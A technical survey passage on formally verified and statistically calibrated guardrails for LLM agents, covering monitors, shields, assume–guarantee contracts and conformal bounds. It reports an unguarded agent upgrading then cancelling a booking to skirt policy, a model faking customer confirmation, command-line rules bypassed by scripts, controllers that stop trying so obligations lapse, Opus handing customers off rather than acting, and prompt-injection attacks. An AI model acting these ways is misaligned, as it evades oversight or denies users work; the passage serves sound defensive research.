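
Verifying the plan did little on its own to prevent violations. The proof covers only runs that follow the plan, and models often deviated from it. The monitor's guarantee for ordering rules holds whatever the model does.

The monitor can't guarantee that the agent follows rules requiring a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. Dafny can ensure that every completed path in the plan includes this step, but in Soteria's default mode the model can ignore the plan. The monitor can then only detect the missing step at the end. The absence of violations of such rules is therefore an experimental result about these models and plans.

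Across 207 tasks and four models, Soteria had no violations. The table compares its success rate with that of the best alternative for each model, which was either another guardrail or no guardrail. Toolathlon is a benchmark of long tasks with files and other tools.

| Model | Airline: best alternative → Soteria | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
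| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Opus improved markedly on retail tasks when it had a plan. Without one, it often gathered all the right information and then handed the customer to a human instead of making the change.

Some of the other gains are less certain. The table reports single runs. When He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini and a smaller planning budget, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Soteria also lowered task completion on Toolathlon, which the success rates don't show. Ignoring violations, Opus completed 30.2% of the tasks without guardrails and 18.6% under Soteria. Planning also raised the cost of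 an airline task with Opus from $0.32 to $0.80.

### Temporal Stream Logic agents: the right instruction, sometimes ignored

An earlier design, from 2024, used synthesis to determine what a model should write next but had no gate to check the result. *Procedural Adherence and Interpretability Through Neuro-Symbolic Generative Agents* (Rothkopf, Zeng and Santolucito, 2025) describes agents built this way, which write choose-your-own-adventure stories under rules such as "the player can visit a cave only after visiting a town and a market".

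They wrote the rules in Temporal Stream Logic, an extension of LTL. Its formulas say when a program should call a function such as "write a passage set in a cave", but leave open what the function does. The synthesized strategy has to be correct for every possible implementation:

there is a strategy σ such that, for every input sequence and every implementation of the functions, the run satisfies φ.

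At each turn in these agents, one call to GPT-4 answers yes-or-no questions about the last passage, such as whether the player is in a cave. The synthesized automaton uses the answers to choose the next instruction, and a second GPT-4 call follows it to write the next passage. A follow-up, *Combining LLM Code Generation with Formal Specifications and Reactive Program Synthesis* (2024), applies the same division of work to software, where synthesis fixes the control structure and a model fills in the remaining functions.

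Rothkopf and colleagues played 75 games of 20 turns for each of four sets of rules and compared the agents with GPT-4 following the same rules in its prompt.

| Rules | With the automaton | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cave only after town and market | 96.0% | 86.6% |
| The same, and the story starts in a forest | 96.0% | 89.3% |
| Cave rule, and a visit to a town after three safe choices | 98.7% | 14.7% |
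| All of these | 97.3% | 16.0% |

GPT-4 did worst when it had to keep count of the player's safe choices, which the automaton does without error. The automaton also chose a correct instruction every time. The remaining failures, nine games out of 300, happened because GPT-4 didn't follow the instruction.

A strategy proved correct for every implementation could still fail with GPT-4 because φ has assumptions. Rothkopf and colleagues' example specification assumes that when the automaton requests a cave passage, the player is in a cave at the next step, and that a request for a market eventually puts the player in one. An implementation that writes a cave scene when asked for a market breaks the cave assumption, so φ is true of that run whatever happens to the story. Rothkopf and colleagues suggest checking each passage and requesting another when it breaks a rule, which would have caught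 some of these failures.

### What the gate does not observe

Checking each passage would still rely on the model's answer to "is the player in a cave?" Every gate depends on what reaches it and on how accurately its propositions describe the world.

The most basic gap is that an action can bypass the gate or pass through it in a form its rules don't cover. For example, one of Soteria's command-line rules bans `rm -rf`, which deletes whole directories. If the rule looks for that text, a short script can delete the same files in a different way without violating it. A general-purpose tool such as a command line can do so many things that controlling calls to it gives only limited control over their effects.

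Labels can be wrong even when every action goes through the gate. Some of AGENT-C's rules require the customer's confirmation before a change. Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records this confirmation, but it is one of the agent's own tools, so the model can satisfy the rule by calling it even if the customer was never asked.

A label can also be correct but out of date. Suppose the robot on the loading dock is at (2, 2), but its position sensor is one step late and reports (4, 2). The shield would allow speed 2, which takes the robot to (0, 2), a lost position. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* deals with this case for robots. AGENT-C also relies on up-to-date data, and it assumes that no other process changes the shop's database while the agent is running.

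Many things that matter aren't represented by any proposition. Soteria's email rules require a non-empty subject and an @ sign in each recipient's address, but they can't stop an agent from sending a false statement to the wrong person. AGENT-C's rules apply to tool calls, so an agent can look up an order in the approved way and then tell the customer something untrue about it. A designer could add propositions about meaning, but for free text, another model would usually have to decide whether they are true.

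In physical systems, rounding can also make a shield allow unsafe actions. SafeTap forbids galloping on slopes above level 8, but if the software rounds a slightly steeper slope down to 8, the shield allows the gallop. Rounding up avoids this but makes the robot more cautious. The shield also doesn't check the robot's movements between steps, so the game is conservative only if someone has shown that nothing bad can happen during them.

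Finally, the rules that the gate enforces can be wrong. Soteria's 98 rules started as model-written drafts, which people checked by hand. He and colleagues still had to correct some rules and add missing ones while auditing the results. They report no violations, but only as measured against the final set of rules.

An example from the Soteria paper shows how an agent can satisfy the rules and still break the policy. The airline allows a customer to cancel a business-class reservation. An agent without guardrails upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, a workaround that the policy does not permit. Soteria would have blocked that run because the agent never checked whether any of the flights had been flown. But an agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again, checked for flown flights and then cancelled would satisfy both of Soteria's cancellation rules.

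Tests on ordinary tasks are unlikely to expose such gaps. A small Qwen model scored 100% for following the rules and 42.1% for task success, whether it used the retail rules Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for AGENT-C or the handwritten ones. Kamath and colleagues compared the two sets only on the harmless tasks, where a missing rule against fraud might never matter.

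## Assumptions about the environment when the environment is a model

Shields hold for every model because they assume nothing about the model's proposals. Most synthesized controllers, however, make assumptions about their environment. The corridor controller, for example, has to keep entering only if the door keeps opening. If a language model now controls the door, the existing proof is useful only if the model satisfies an assumption written for a door.

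### When a proof carries over

Suppose a tool has returned a controller σ for an assumption A and a guarantee G, with a proof that

for every input sequence u, trace(σ, u) ⊨ A → G.

Now a model joins the environment. The guarantee G still holds on every run if two premises are true:

1. The model sets only variables that were already uncontrolled inputs in that game, and its values arrive when the game expects inputs.
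2. On every run, the model and the rest of the world together satisfy A.

To see why, take any run. By the first premise, its inputs form some sequence u. The theorem covers every u, so the run satisfies A → G. By the second premise, the run satisfies A, so it also satisfies G. This holds even if the model watches the controller and adapts to it, because each run contains only one input sequence.

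*Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) uses the standard terms: a *valid implementation* of a contract satisfies A → G, and a *valid environment* satisfies A. So the model and the world must together form a valid environment.

Their main example, an emergency-braking system, shows why "together" matters. The braking supervisor assumes that, again and again, the road is clear, meaning that the "urgent" and "warning" conditions are both off at the same time. The specification they adapted assumed only that each condition is off again and again, not necessarily at the same time as the other. Traffic that alternates between the two conditions would satisfy that weaker assumption and still keep the car from ever moving. The corridor example had the same gap when the door opened at even steps and the model proposed at odd ones.

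The example also shows that one component's guarantee can support another's assumption. The vehicle component assumes that it will receive a command to move again and again, and the supervisor guarantees that it will. If a language model replaced the supervisor, the vehicle's proof would rest on an assumption that nobody had established.

### Specifications written for doors and sensors

The first premise fails if the model drives the robot, since *enter* was an output in the original game. It can also fail if the model runs the door but can move the robot some other way, such as through a maintenance command, because the controller then no longer decides alone when the robot enters.

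The game also needs one true-or-false value for *open* in every round, but a model may take several seconds to answer and may answer with a paragraph. Trusted code has to turn the answer into a value and supply one while the model is still working. If that code repeats the last value, *open* may be out of date.

The second premise is usually harder to meet. Here are three assumptions from specifications described earlier, with the reasons they hold for physical devices:

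| Assumption | Why it holds for the device | What a model could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| The door opens again and again | A timer or the people using the building open it | Leave it closed forever |
| A lift request stays on until the lift arrives | The button latches | Cancel the request halfway |
| The slope changes by at most two levels per step | The ground is continuous and the robot is slow | Report level 2 and then level 9 from two camera images |

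Trusted code can repair the second row by latching the model's requests. The assumption then describes the latch, so it holds whatever the model outputs. The same approach works less well for the slope. A filter could limit the reported slope to two levels of change per step, which would make the assumption true of the reports. But if the ground had risen to level 9 and the model had at first failed to report it, the filtered report would lag behind the ground, and the robot might gallop where it shouldn't.

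No filter can repair the first row unless it is allowed to open the door itself.

### What remains after a broken assumption

Under the plain reading of the arrow, a run on which A fails carries no guarantee at all. The strict reading, which the synthesis tool of Conner and colleagues uses, preserves more. What survives depends on the kind of assumption that the model breaks:

| The model breaks | Still guaranteed under the strict reading |
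|---|---|
| A recurring assumption, such as GF open | All safety guarantees, but not the recurring ones |
| A safety assumption, at step t | The safety guarantees before step t, and nothing from then on |

This makes one bad output more damaging than permanent inaction. If the model never opens the door, the robot stops making progress but still won't walk into the door. A single report of an impossible jump in slope, however, ends every guarantee for the rest of the run, even if all the model's later reports are accurate. A designer who needs assumptions about a model should therefore try to keep them out of the safety part, or have trusted code enforce them.

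One response to a breached assumption is to repair the controller while the robot is running. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a factory robot that carries a cup between two tables. The specification assumes that the cup changes between full and empty only while it is on a table, and it forbids an empty cup in one region of the floor. The cup becomes empty while the robot is carrying it towards that region.

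The INPROVF software describes the situation to a language model in English, and the model proposes new robot skills. Here, a useful skill would take the robot back towards the loading table to put down the cup and wait for a refill. A tool adds the violation and the new skills to the specification and checks whether the result is realizable. If it isn't, the tool works out how the environment could defeat the robot and gives the model this information so it can try again. The model is a specification author here because its output changes the game before the tool solves it. Meng and colleagues tested the method on 12 violations.

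A violation here is a current state, a robot action and a next state that together break a safety assumption, so the method doesn't cover recurring assumptions such as GF open. The check also assumes that the robot can carry out the new skill as described.

If the environment is a model, the specification may need repair more than once. Each breach adds a behaviour that the repaired specification must allow, and the model can keep producing new breaches. Repeated repairs therefore move the specification towards one that assumes nothing about the model, and such a specification may be unrealizable.

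### Controllers that make the assumption fail

Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, warn that engineers may choose assumptions to make a specification realizable, whether or not the real environment satisfies them. In their example, an arbiter shares a bus between two clients. It must eventually grant every request, but it must not grant anything while a third party has locked the bus. To make these requirements realizable, the specification assumes that the bus is never locked.

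Georgescu and colleagues discuss two weaker assumptions that would keep all the guarantees. One is that the bus is unlocked infinitely often, which works like GF open in the corridor. The other is G(grant → unlocked), meaning that the bus is never locked while a client has access.

The second assumption is risky because it is logically the same as the arbiter's own rule, "no grant while locked". If the lock stays on forever while a client keeps requesting access, an arbiter that follows the rule never grants the request. The assumption then holds, a guarantee fails, and the arbiter loses. An arbiter that grants the request breaks the rule and the assumption at the same moment, so it wins under the plain reading. Every winning arbiter would therefore eventually grant access to a locked bus if the lock stayed on.

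An automatic check can find specifications that allow this. Conner and colleagues use a method by Shahar Maoz and Jan Oliver Ringert that keeps the assumptions but replaces the system's side with no restrictions and a single goal, GF false, which is impossible. The system can then win only by making the environment break an assumption. If it can do so from some state that the environment can reach, the original specification is *not well-separated*.

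The corridor specification passes. The controller sets only *enter*, and nothing it does with *enter* can stop the door from opening.

Assumptions about language models are less likely to pass because a model, unlike a door that can open on its own, usually produces output only when a program calls it. Suppose a gate requests proposals from a model, and the specification assumes that "whenever a request is outstanding, an acceptable proposal eventually arrives". The gate can make this assumption false by sending one request, receiving an unacceptable proposal and never calling the model again.

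### Robot supervisors that stopped trying

Conner and colleagues found this behaviour in supervisors for robots. Their supervisors activate capabilities, such as "move the robot" or "place the item", and the environment reports at the next step whether the capability succeeded. If every attempt may fail, the environment can block any task, so the specification needs some statement about success, and they compared several.

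The first was an assumption for each capability:

GF(active → X completed).

This assumption is too weak, because it holds at any step when the capability is inactive. In a simulated delivery task, the supervisor had to log each failure before it could retry. The move capability was inactive during logging, so the environment could fail every move and still satisfy the assumption, which made the specification unrealizable.

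The natural fix was a memory bit, *pending*, that the supervisor sets when it first tries a capability and that stays on until the capability succeeds:

GF(pending → X completed).

Logging no longer satisfies the assumption, and the specification is now realizable. But success can only follow an attempt, so if the supervisor stops trying after a failure, *pending* stays on and the assumption fails permanently. The supervisor then has no obligation to finish the delivery.

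Conner and colleagues ran 44 trials of this version of the delivery task, using two encodings and 22 orderings of the variables. All 44 specifications were realizable, but every strategy the synthesis tool returned contained cycles from which the robot could never reach the goal. In one of these cycles, the supervisor keeps activating "place the item" and never activates a move again, which breaks no safety guarantee.

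Adding a guarantee that the supervisor keeps retrying didn't help. In the delivery task and in a smaller coffee-machine example, the tool returned a strategy with the same states and transitions as before. The new guarantee was recurring, so the broken assumption meant the supervisor no longer had to meet it or the other recurring guarantees.

The well-separation check flagged these specifications, but it also flagged some that led to good controllers. In a river-crossing puzzle, the version with *pending* was not well-separated, yet the controller worked. In the delivery task, even the designs that led to working supervisors failed the check, because of an assumption that the robot never carries two items. The check ignores the system's guarantees, including the one that stops the robot from picking up a second item. When the researchers applied the assumption to the next state instead of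 the current one, five of the seven configurations they retested passed, while the two with the real defect still failed.

So the check can reveal that a specification allows cheating, but we have to inspect a particular controller to find out whether it cheats. Conner and colleagues built an auditor that searches the finished strategy for cycles with no path to the goal and blocks any controller that has one. A controller that passes can still fail to finish, for instance by staying forever in a cycle that has an exit.

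They recommend a version that makes no assumption about success and instead weakens the guarantee so that, infinitely often, either the robot reaches its goal or some attempt fails. Without the memory bit, this was the only version that led to usable controllers in all six of their comparisons under both encodings. It guarantees that the robot reaches its goal only if the total number of failures is finite. For a gate that calls a language model, the equivalent guarantee would be that either the task gets done or the model keeps giving unusable answers. This is weaker than most users would want, but the gate can't satisfy it by giving up.

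### Evidence about a door and evidence about a model

No finite log can establish GF open, since a door that has opened a million times could stay shut from now on. Engineers usually justify the assumption by how the door works. They can inspect the timer and the motor, look up their failure rates and arrange maintenance, and the text of an email doesn't make the door open less often.

Nobody can yet prove by inspecting a language model that it will keep proposing permitted actions. The evidence that it will comes mostly from tests, and its behaviour can change when it reads different text or when the model itself is changed.

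Xiao and colleagues, who developed the ContrAgent monitor, measured the second effect on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures. With the procedure in its prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly avoided 94% of forbidden tasks, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite avoided 45% with the same prompts. An engineer who had used the first result to justify an assumption would have had to justify it again after switching to the cheaper model. These models are old by now, and newer ones may do much better, but a test result still supports an assumption only about the model tested.

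Tests can support a bound on how often a model errs in cases like those tested, but a worst-case proof needs an assumption that holds on every run.

### Enforced, delegated and broken rules

If an assumption about a model is hard to justify, it helps to know which guarantees need it. The Formal Context Protocol, Shashank's method for checking AI-generated work, sorts an agent's rules by whether they need such an assumption. It treats the model's proposal as a free input and tries to prove each rule about the *scaffold*, the ordinary code that decides which proposals take effect.

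- A rule is *enforced* if the scaffold satisfies it for every sequence of proposals.
- A rule is *delegated* if that proof fails but succeeds once the model keeps a contract. The contract is the same rule, applied to what would happen if the proposal went through unchanged.
- A rule is *broken* if the scaffold can violate it even when the model keeps the contract.

Three possible gates for the corridor fall into different classes under the rule G(enter → open):

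| Gate | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| enter = propose ∧ open | Enforced | The proposal makes no difference when the door is closed |
| enter = propose | Delegated | Safe as long as the model proposes only at an open door |
| enter = the previous step's proposal | Broken | The door may close between the proposal and the entry |

The guarantee for a rule may depend on assumptions about the rest of the world even when the rule is enforced. If the rule is instead delegated to the model, the guarantee also depends on an assumption about the model, and it holds only until the model first makes a proposal that breaks the contract.

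Shashank applied this to an assistant that handles returns for an online store. The assistant has seven tools and eleven rules, nine of which the method could check. Two of the rules conflict when a customer presses the button to talk to a human. The assistant must hand the customer over at once, but it must also ask whether they need anything else before ending the conversation. A solver found the conflict in 0.18 seconds, before any agent had run.

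The study compared ten scaffolds: a guarded program of 91 lines of Python, a plain loop that runs whatever the model proposes, and eight copies of the guarded program, each with a one-line bug.

The guarded program enforced eight of the nine rules and broke the ninth, which was part of the conflict. The plain loop delegated all nine, and the solver's first attack was a $406 refund in the opening turn. Six of the eight bugs changed an enforced rule into a delegated one. One of these bugs, for example, stopped tying a customer's confirmation to a particular order, so the model could have used it to refund a different order.

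Such bugs have no visible effect while the model behaves well, as it did in this study. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each played the assistant in six scenarios, for a total of 18 runs and 82 turns. All three ignored a planted note claiming that a refund was pre-approved and needed no confirmation. The guard never had to block a proposal, but it had to force a handover when a customer failed the identity check twice, because all three models explained the failure without proposing one.

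These runs alone give little reason to prefer the guarded program to most of its buggy copies. The solver's attacks showed the difference between the designs more clearly. When replayed, they made the plain loop break all nine rules, while the guarded program broke only the one affected by the conflict.

A rule's class also depends on what the rule is taken to require. For example, the store requires special treatment for refunds over $150. If blocking the refund is enough, the guarded program enforces the rule. If the assistant must also hand the customer over, the rule is delegated, because the guarded program leaves the handover to the model.

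### A rule on the wrong side of the arrow

In Shashank's hardware study, one agent turned the rule against adding items to a full queue into an assumption about the producer. The method requires a guarantee only while all assumptions have held since the start, so adding a single item to a full queue ends every obligation, even if the producer follows the rule from then on. A hardware producer might have a circuit that prevents this, but a language model submitting jobs could do it with one mistaken call.

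Two of the method's checks exposed the mistake. One proved that two of the agent's properties could never be violated under its assumptions. The other found that every one of the agent's formulas was weaker than a second agent's.

That comparison has to keep each agent's assumptions with its own guarantees. An earlier version of the software pooled them, so the agent's assumption also weakened the formulas meant to check that assumption, and the software wrongly certified four requirements. The safer default is to make a rule about how a model should use a tool a guarantee of the gate, because if the gate can't provide it, the specification becomes unrealizable and the problem is noticed.

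### The same contract with the model as the system

Xiao and colleagues use the arrow differently in ContrAgent. In their contracts the agent is the system, so the guarantee is about the agent's behaviour and the assumption is about everything else. Tool calls and their arguments count as the agent's variables. Tool results, user messages, permissions and the actions of other agents belong to the environment.

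One of their example contracts assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorization data, and it guarantees that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. In a synthesis game for a gate, the agent's proposed refund would instead be an uncontrolled input. Writing the contract from the agent's side doesn't make the model obey it, and nobody proves that the model does. A monitor can use the contract to detect violations and to tell whether the policy service or the agent failed.

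For each contract, the monitor reports one of three values:

- FAIL: the agent has permanently broken the guarantee, and the assumption hasn't permanently failed.
- IDLE: the assumption has permanently failed.
- ACTIVE: neither has happened so far.

If the agent tries to refund more than the limit, the contract goes to FAIL and the monitor blocks the call. If the policy service returns invalid data, the contract goes to IDLE, and the operator knows to look at the service. The monitor can also withhold the invalid data from the agent, but this doesn't undo anything the tool has already done.

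The final verdict on a recorded session follows the plain reading of the arrow, so it can excuse a violation that happened before the assumption failed. Suppose the agent issues an improper refund and the policy service fails an hour later. The assumption is false for the session as a whole, so the final verdict is IDLE, even though the agent broke the guarantee while the service was still working. The verdicts at earlier steps would show the violation. The strict reading avoids this problem for safety guarantees because a later failure of the assumption doesn't cancel an earlier obligation.

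In live tests on SOPBench, ContrAgent let Gemini 2.5 Flash complete almost as many permitted tasks as it did without any rules:

| Setup | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks avoided | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

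With Flash-Lite, ContrAgent's safety score stayed at 98%, as expected, because its check doesn't depend on the model. The share of permitted tasks completed fell from 90% to 68%, because Flash-Lite is a weaker agent and the monitor doesn't improve its ability to complete tasks.

Xiao and colleagues also replayed recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in tool results. Across 22 models, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks would have cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. But the contracts used the benchmark's list of legitimate targets for each task, which a real deployment might not have. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call. In some of these, the harm was in the agent's written reply.

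On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records labelled safe or unsafe, ContrAgent had an F1 score of 91.8% and GPT-4o, used as a judge, scored 74.4%. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one measure.

The monitor also found violations in sessions that looked successful. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, Claude 3.7 reached the right final result in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain. On every one of those tasks, it broke a procedural rule in at least one of the four attempts. Most of this came from one rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks with four successes and no violations was 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains.

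## Statistical bounds on translation and guarantees against every behaviour

A synthesis proof can't show that a model-written formula φ̂ matches the intended φ*, but a pipeline can give a statistical guarantee that limits how often the two fail to match on requests that resemble a calibration set. The guarantee in *NL2RCtrl* comes closest to what a user wants because it limits the risk of a wrong controller, while most others limit the risk of a wrong formula.

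### From ten formulas to one controller

The pipeline works on requests about one fixed system, such as a vehicle on a known map. For each request:

1. A language model translates the request ten times. Software discards any formula that is malformed, uses unknown propositions or has no satisfying trace.
2. Software puts logically equivalent formulas into the same group and ranks the groups by size.
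3. It takes one formula from each of the k largest groups and joins them with "and" to make a combined formula, Φₖ.
4. A synthesis tool tries to build a controller for Φₖ. If it fails for Φₖ, or for a combination of fewer groups, the pipeline abstains and the user gets nothing.

Joining formulas helps when some translations are too weak. In the corridor, suppose six of the ten translations assume G open and the other four correctly assume GF open. With k = 1, the tool solves only the formula that assumes G open, which lets the robot walk into the door after it first closes. With k = 2, the controller must satisfy both formulas. The correct one implies the other, so together they are equivalent to φ*. If all ten translations assume G open, no value of k helps.

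### The calibration rule with 99 cases

Engineers choose k in advance, using requests for which someone has already written φ*. A case counts as a loss if the pipeline issues a controller and Φₖ doesn't imply φ*. For a risk target α, the rule picks the smallest k with

(losses + 1) / (cases + 1) ≤ α.

With 99 cases and α = 0.05, the rule allows at most four losses. If there are nine losses at k = 1, six at k = 2 and four at k = 3, the rule selects k = 3. If every k gives more than four losses, the pipeline abstains on every request. With fewer than 19 cases, no k would qualify, even one with zero losses.

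The theorem is then

Pr(the pipeline issues a controller and the controller can violate φ*) ≤ α.

The statistical bound requires synthesis to be sound, so that every issued controller satisfies Φₖ. It also requires the calibration cases and the new request to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. The new request is then no more likely than any calibration case to be unusual.

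To prove the bound, let k′ be the smallest k at which the new request and the 99 old ones together have at most five losses (or permanent abstention, if there is no such k). The order of the cases doesn't affect k′, and the new request is equally likely to be any of the 100, so its chance of being a loss at k′ is at most 5%. The rule's choice of k is at least k′, because at most four losses among 99 cases means at most five among 100. Raising k never creates a loss, since the formula only gets stricter and the pipeline only issues fewer controllers. So the chance of a loss at the chosen k is also at most 5%.

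### What the bound leaves out

The experiment used a vehicle that moves among coloured regions, with 300 specifications for calibration and 826 for testing. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote the formulas. The last column of the table below is the second column divided by the third.

| Method and risk target | Issued and counted as wrong | Issued | Wrong among issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| One translation, no target | 22.68% | 88.54% | 25.6% |
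| *NL2RCtrl*, 10% | 0% | 0% | – |
| *NL2RCtrl*, 15% | 13.49% | 84.55% | 16.0% |
| *NL2RCtrl*, 20% | 16.40% | 86.33% | 19.0% |
| *NL2RCtrl*, 25% | 22.89% | 89.54% | 25.6% |

The theorem bounds the share of all requests that result in a wrong controller (second column). A user who has just received a controller cares about the share of issued controllers that are wrong (last column), which is slightly above 15% at a target of 15%. The gap between the two could be much larger. A pipeline that issued controllers for only one request in ten could get half of them wrong and still meet a 5% target.

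At a target of 10%, the pipeline issued nothing, because calibration still had too many losses even after combining all the groups. On the full benchmark, combining all the groups raised the share of requests with a satisfiable formula that implied φ* from 72.61% to 82.22%. Asking the model ten times doesn't correct a mistake that it makes every time. The counts are somewhat strict, though, because a controller can satisfy φ* even when Φₖ doesn't imply it.

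*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) examines bounds on the error rate among issued outputs. If a share μ of all outputs is wrong and the pipeline can only withhold outputs, it must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of them to bring that error rate down to α. This minimum assumes a score that picks out the wrong outputs perfectly, so that every withheld output is wrong. Reducing the 25.6% in the first row to 5% would require withholding at least 22% of the controllers.

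Real scores are much worse than that. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scores a formula by translating it back into English and checking whether repeated translations agree. It bounds the same kind of joint event, but for formulas instead of controllers. At a 10% target, the method accepted 34.7% of GPT-5.2's translations into signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical signals. It accepted none of the LTL translations, because more than half of them were wrong. Part of the difficulty was that 114 instructions in the data had conflicting reference formulas.

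### Building the formula one symbol at a time

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a different method, which gives a bound on every translation but sometimes has to ask the user. A model builds the formula symbol by symbol. At each step, GPT-4o answers the same question ten times, and software keeps the answers whose frequency passes a calibrated threshold. If one answer remains, it goes into the formula. If several remain, DeepSeek V3 answers too, and software keeps only the answers that both models support. If there are still several, the user chooses.

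The theorem guarantees that the finished formula is equivalent to the request with probability at least 1 − α, assuming that requests are independent draws from one distribution and that the user picks the right answer whenever it is offered.

| Target | Correct formulas | Formulas that needed the user | Correct on new kinds of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 0% | 79.5% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 2.5% | 80.5% |
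| 99% | 99.24% | 4% | 84.5% |

These rates are far higher than the vehicle results, but the tasks were probably easier, since the same method without calibration or help already got 87.4% of a similar set right. Exchangeability fails in the last column because the calibration set contained deliveries, while the new tasks involved communication, conversation with people and exploration.

Each question includes the formula so far, so it depends on earlier answers, a problem that gets much worse when a model acts. To handle this, Sundarsingh and colleagues calibrated whole sequences rather than treating the steps as separate cases. They scored each sequence by the lowest frequency that either model gave to a correct answer at any step. The calibration sequences always contain the correct earlier answers. This matches a new translation until its first mistake, after which the translation has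 failed anyway.

### The same premises for a model that acts

Suppose an engineer wants a bound of this kind for a model that sends proposals to the corridor gate. The steps in a run aren't exchangeable, because the model's input at step 300 includes history that it partly wrote. The engineer therefore can't treat each step as a case, scored by whether the proposal broke a rule.

Two papers give evidence that this history matters. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that Gemma3 12B did significantly better on a long task when a shorter context window hid more of its past errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites 2,518 recorded runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. It also warns that harder tasks may explain part of the pattern in observational data.

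Another person may also choose the text the model reads. Someone who asks for a controller normally wants it to work, but a customer who wants a forbidden refund can try different wordings until one succeeds. Calibration on ordinary customers is a poor guide to how the model will behave with that customer. In Kamath and colleagues' retail tests without their gate, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went wrong about four times as often under attack as in ordinary tasks.

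Then there is the number of chances to fail. A translation error happens once per specification. If a formula has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, that figure doesn't grow with the controller's running time, whether it runs for an hour or ten years. A pipeline samples an acting model again at every step. With an independent 0.1% chance of a breach each time, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 steps is

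1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To keep this below 5%, the chance of a breach per step would have to be under about 1 in 19,500. An engineer would need about 58,000 test steps without a breach to be 95% confident that the chance is that low. On an infinite trace, any fixed positive chance per step makes a breach certain.

Independence is doubtful, and without it we can infer very little from the average rate per step about how many runs contain a breach. If runs have 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1% could mean that the model breaches at every step in one run out of 1,000 and never in the others, so that only 0.1% of runs contain a breach. It could also mean that every run contains exactly one breach, at a random step.

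Researchers also haven't settled how the risk of failure changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested a roughly constant rate of failure per minute of human working time, but in 2026 he concluded that the rate falls as a task goes on. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Zhao shows that success curves from single runs can't establish such a fall. If every task has a constant rate but some tasks are harder than others, the pooled curve will still look as if the rate falls, because runs on the hard tasks fail early. Using repeated runs from the evaluator METR, Zhao found evidence against a falling rate for five frontier models. But that result relies on assumptions that can't be tested with the data, and in a later release of the data it depended on how METR had obtained the human times. These findings concern failure at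 a task, and rule breaches may follow a different pattern.

### Whole runs as the unit

Calibrating whole sequences also works for acting models, within limits. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, treat an entire run of an agent as one case, so the steps inside it can depend on each other in any way. Their gate scores each proposed tool call and stops the agent before the first call whose score is above a threshold. A run counts as a loss if any harm on a fixed list occurred before the stop. They replay recorded runs at each threshold and pick the highest threshold that satisfies the same corrected count as above. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) also calibrates whole runs.

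Their experiment shows why the choice of unit matters. On AgentDojo, with two 14-billion-parameter agents, they also calibrated a gate on harm per executed step. This gate kept the per-step rate within its target, but at three of the four reported settings, harm occurred in 13.3% to 22.5% of runs, exactly as often as with no gate. The per-step rate can stay low in such runs because one harmful email among many harmless calls barely changes it.

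A statistical guarantee for a model that acts can be valid, but only for runs like the recorded ones. It doesn't apply if an attacker adapts to the gate. It also doesn't apply if the gate sends warnings or allows retries, because the agent then behaves differently from the agent in the recordings. Most gates for tool-using agents allow retries, so their designers would have to record new runs with the gate switched on. As with translation, a strict target can leave little to use, and at the strictest settings the gates stopped almost every run.

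### Winning with probability one

Randomness has another use that needs no calibration data. The gate enter = propose ∧ open keeps the robot entering only under the assumption GF(open ∧ propose), which a model that never proposes violates. Suppose instead that the model proposes with probability at least 1% at every step, regardless of the history so far and the door's current state, and that the door keeps opening.

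The chance that the model stays silent through the next n openings is at most 0.99ⁿ. This bound is 37% for 100 openings and 0.004% for 1,000, and it tends to zero as n grows. The same bound holds from any later step, so with probability one the model proposes at an open door infinitely often, and the robot keeps entering. Game theorists call this winning *almost surely*.

The trace on which the model never proposes has probability zero, but "for every m" still includes it, so the almost-sure theorem holds and the worst-case theorem fails. The almost-sure theorem relies on the model proposing at random, which an adversary need not do.

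The argument depends on the fixed minimum. The model that learned the door's state one step late could propose entry at half of all steps but never when the door is open. Or suppose the model proposes entry with probability 1/2 at the first opening, 1/4 at the second, 1/8 at the third and so on. Every chance is positive, but the expected number of entries is one, so with probability one the entries eventually stop. In about 29% of runs the robot never enters at all.

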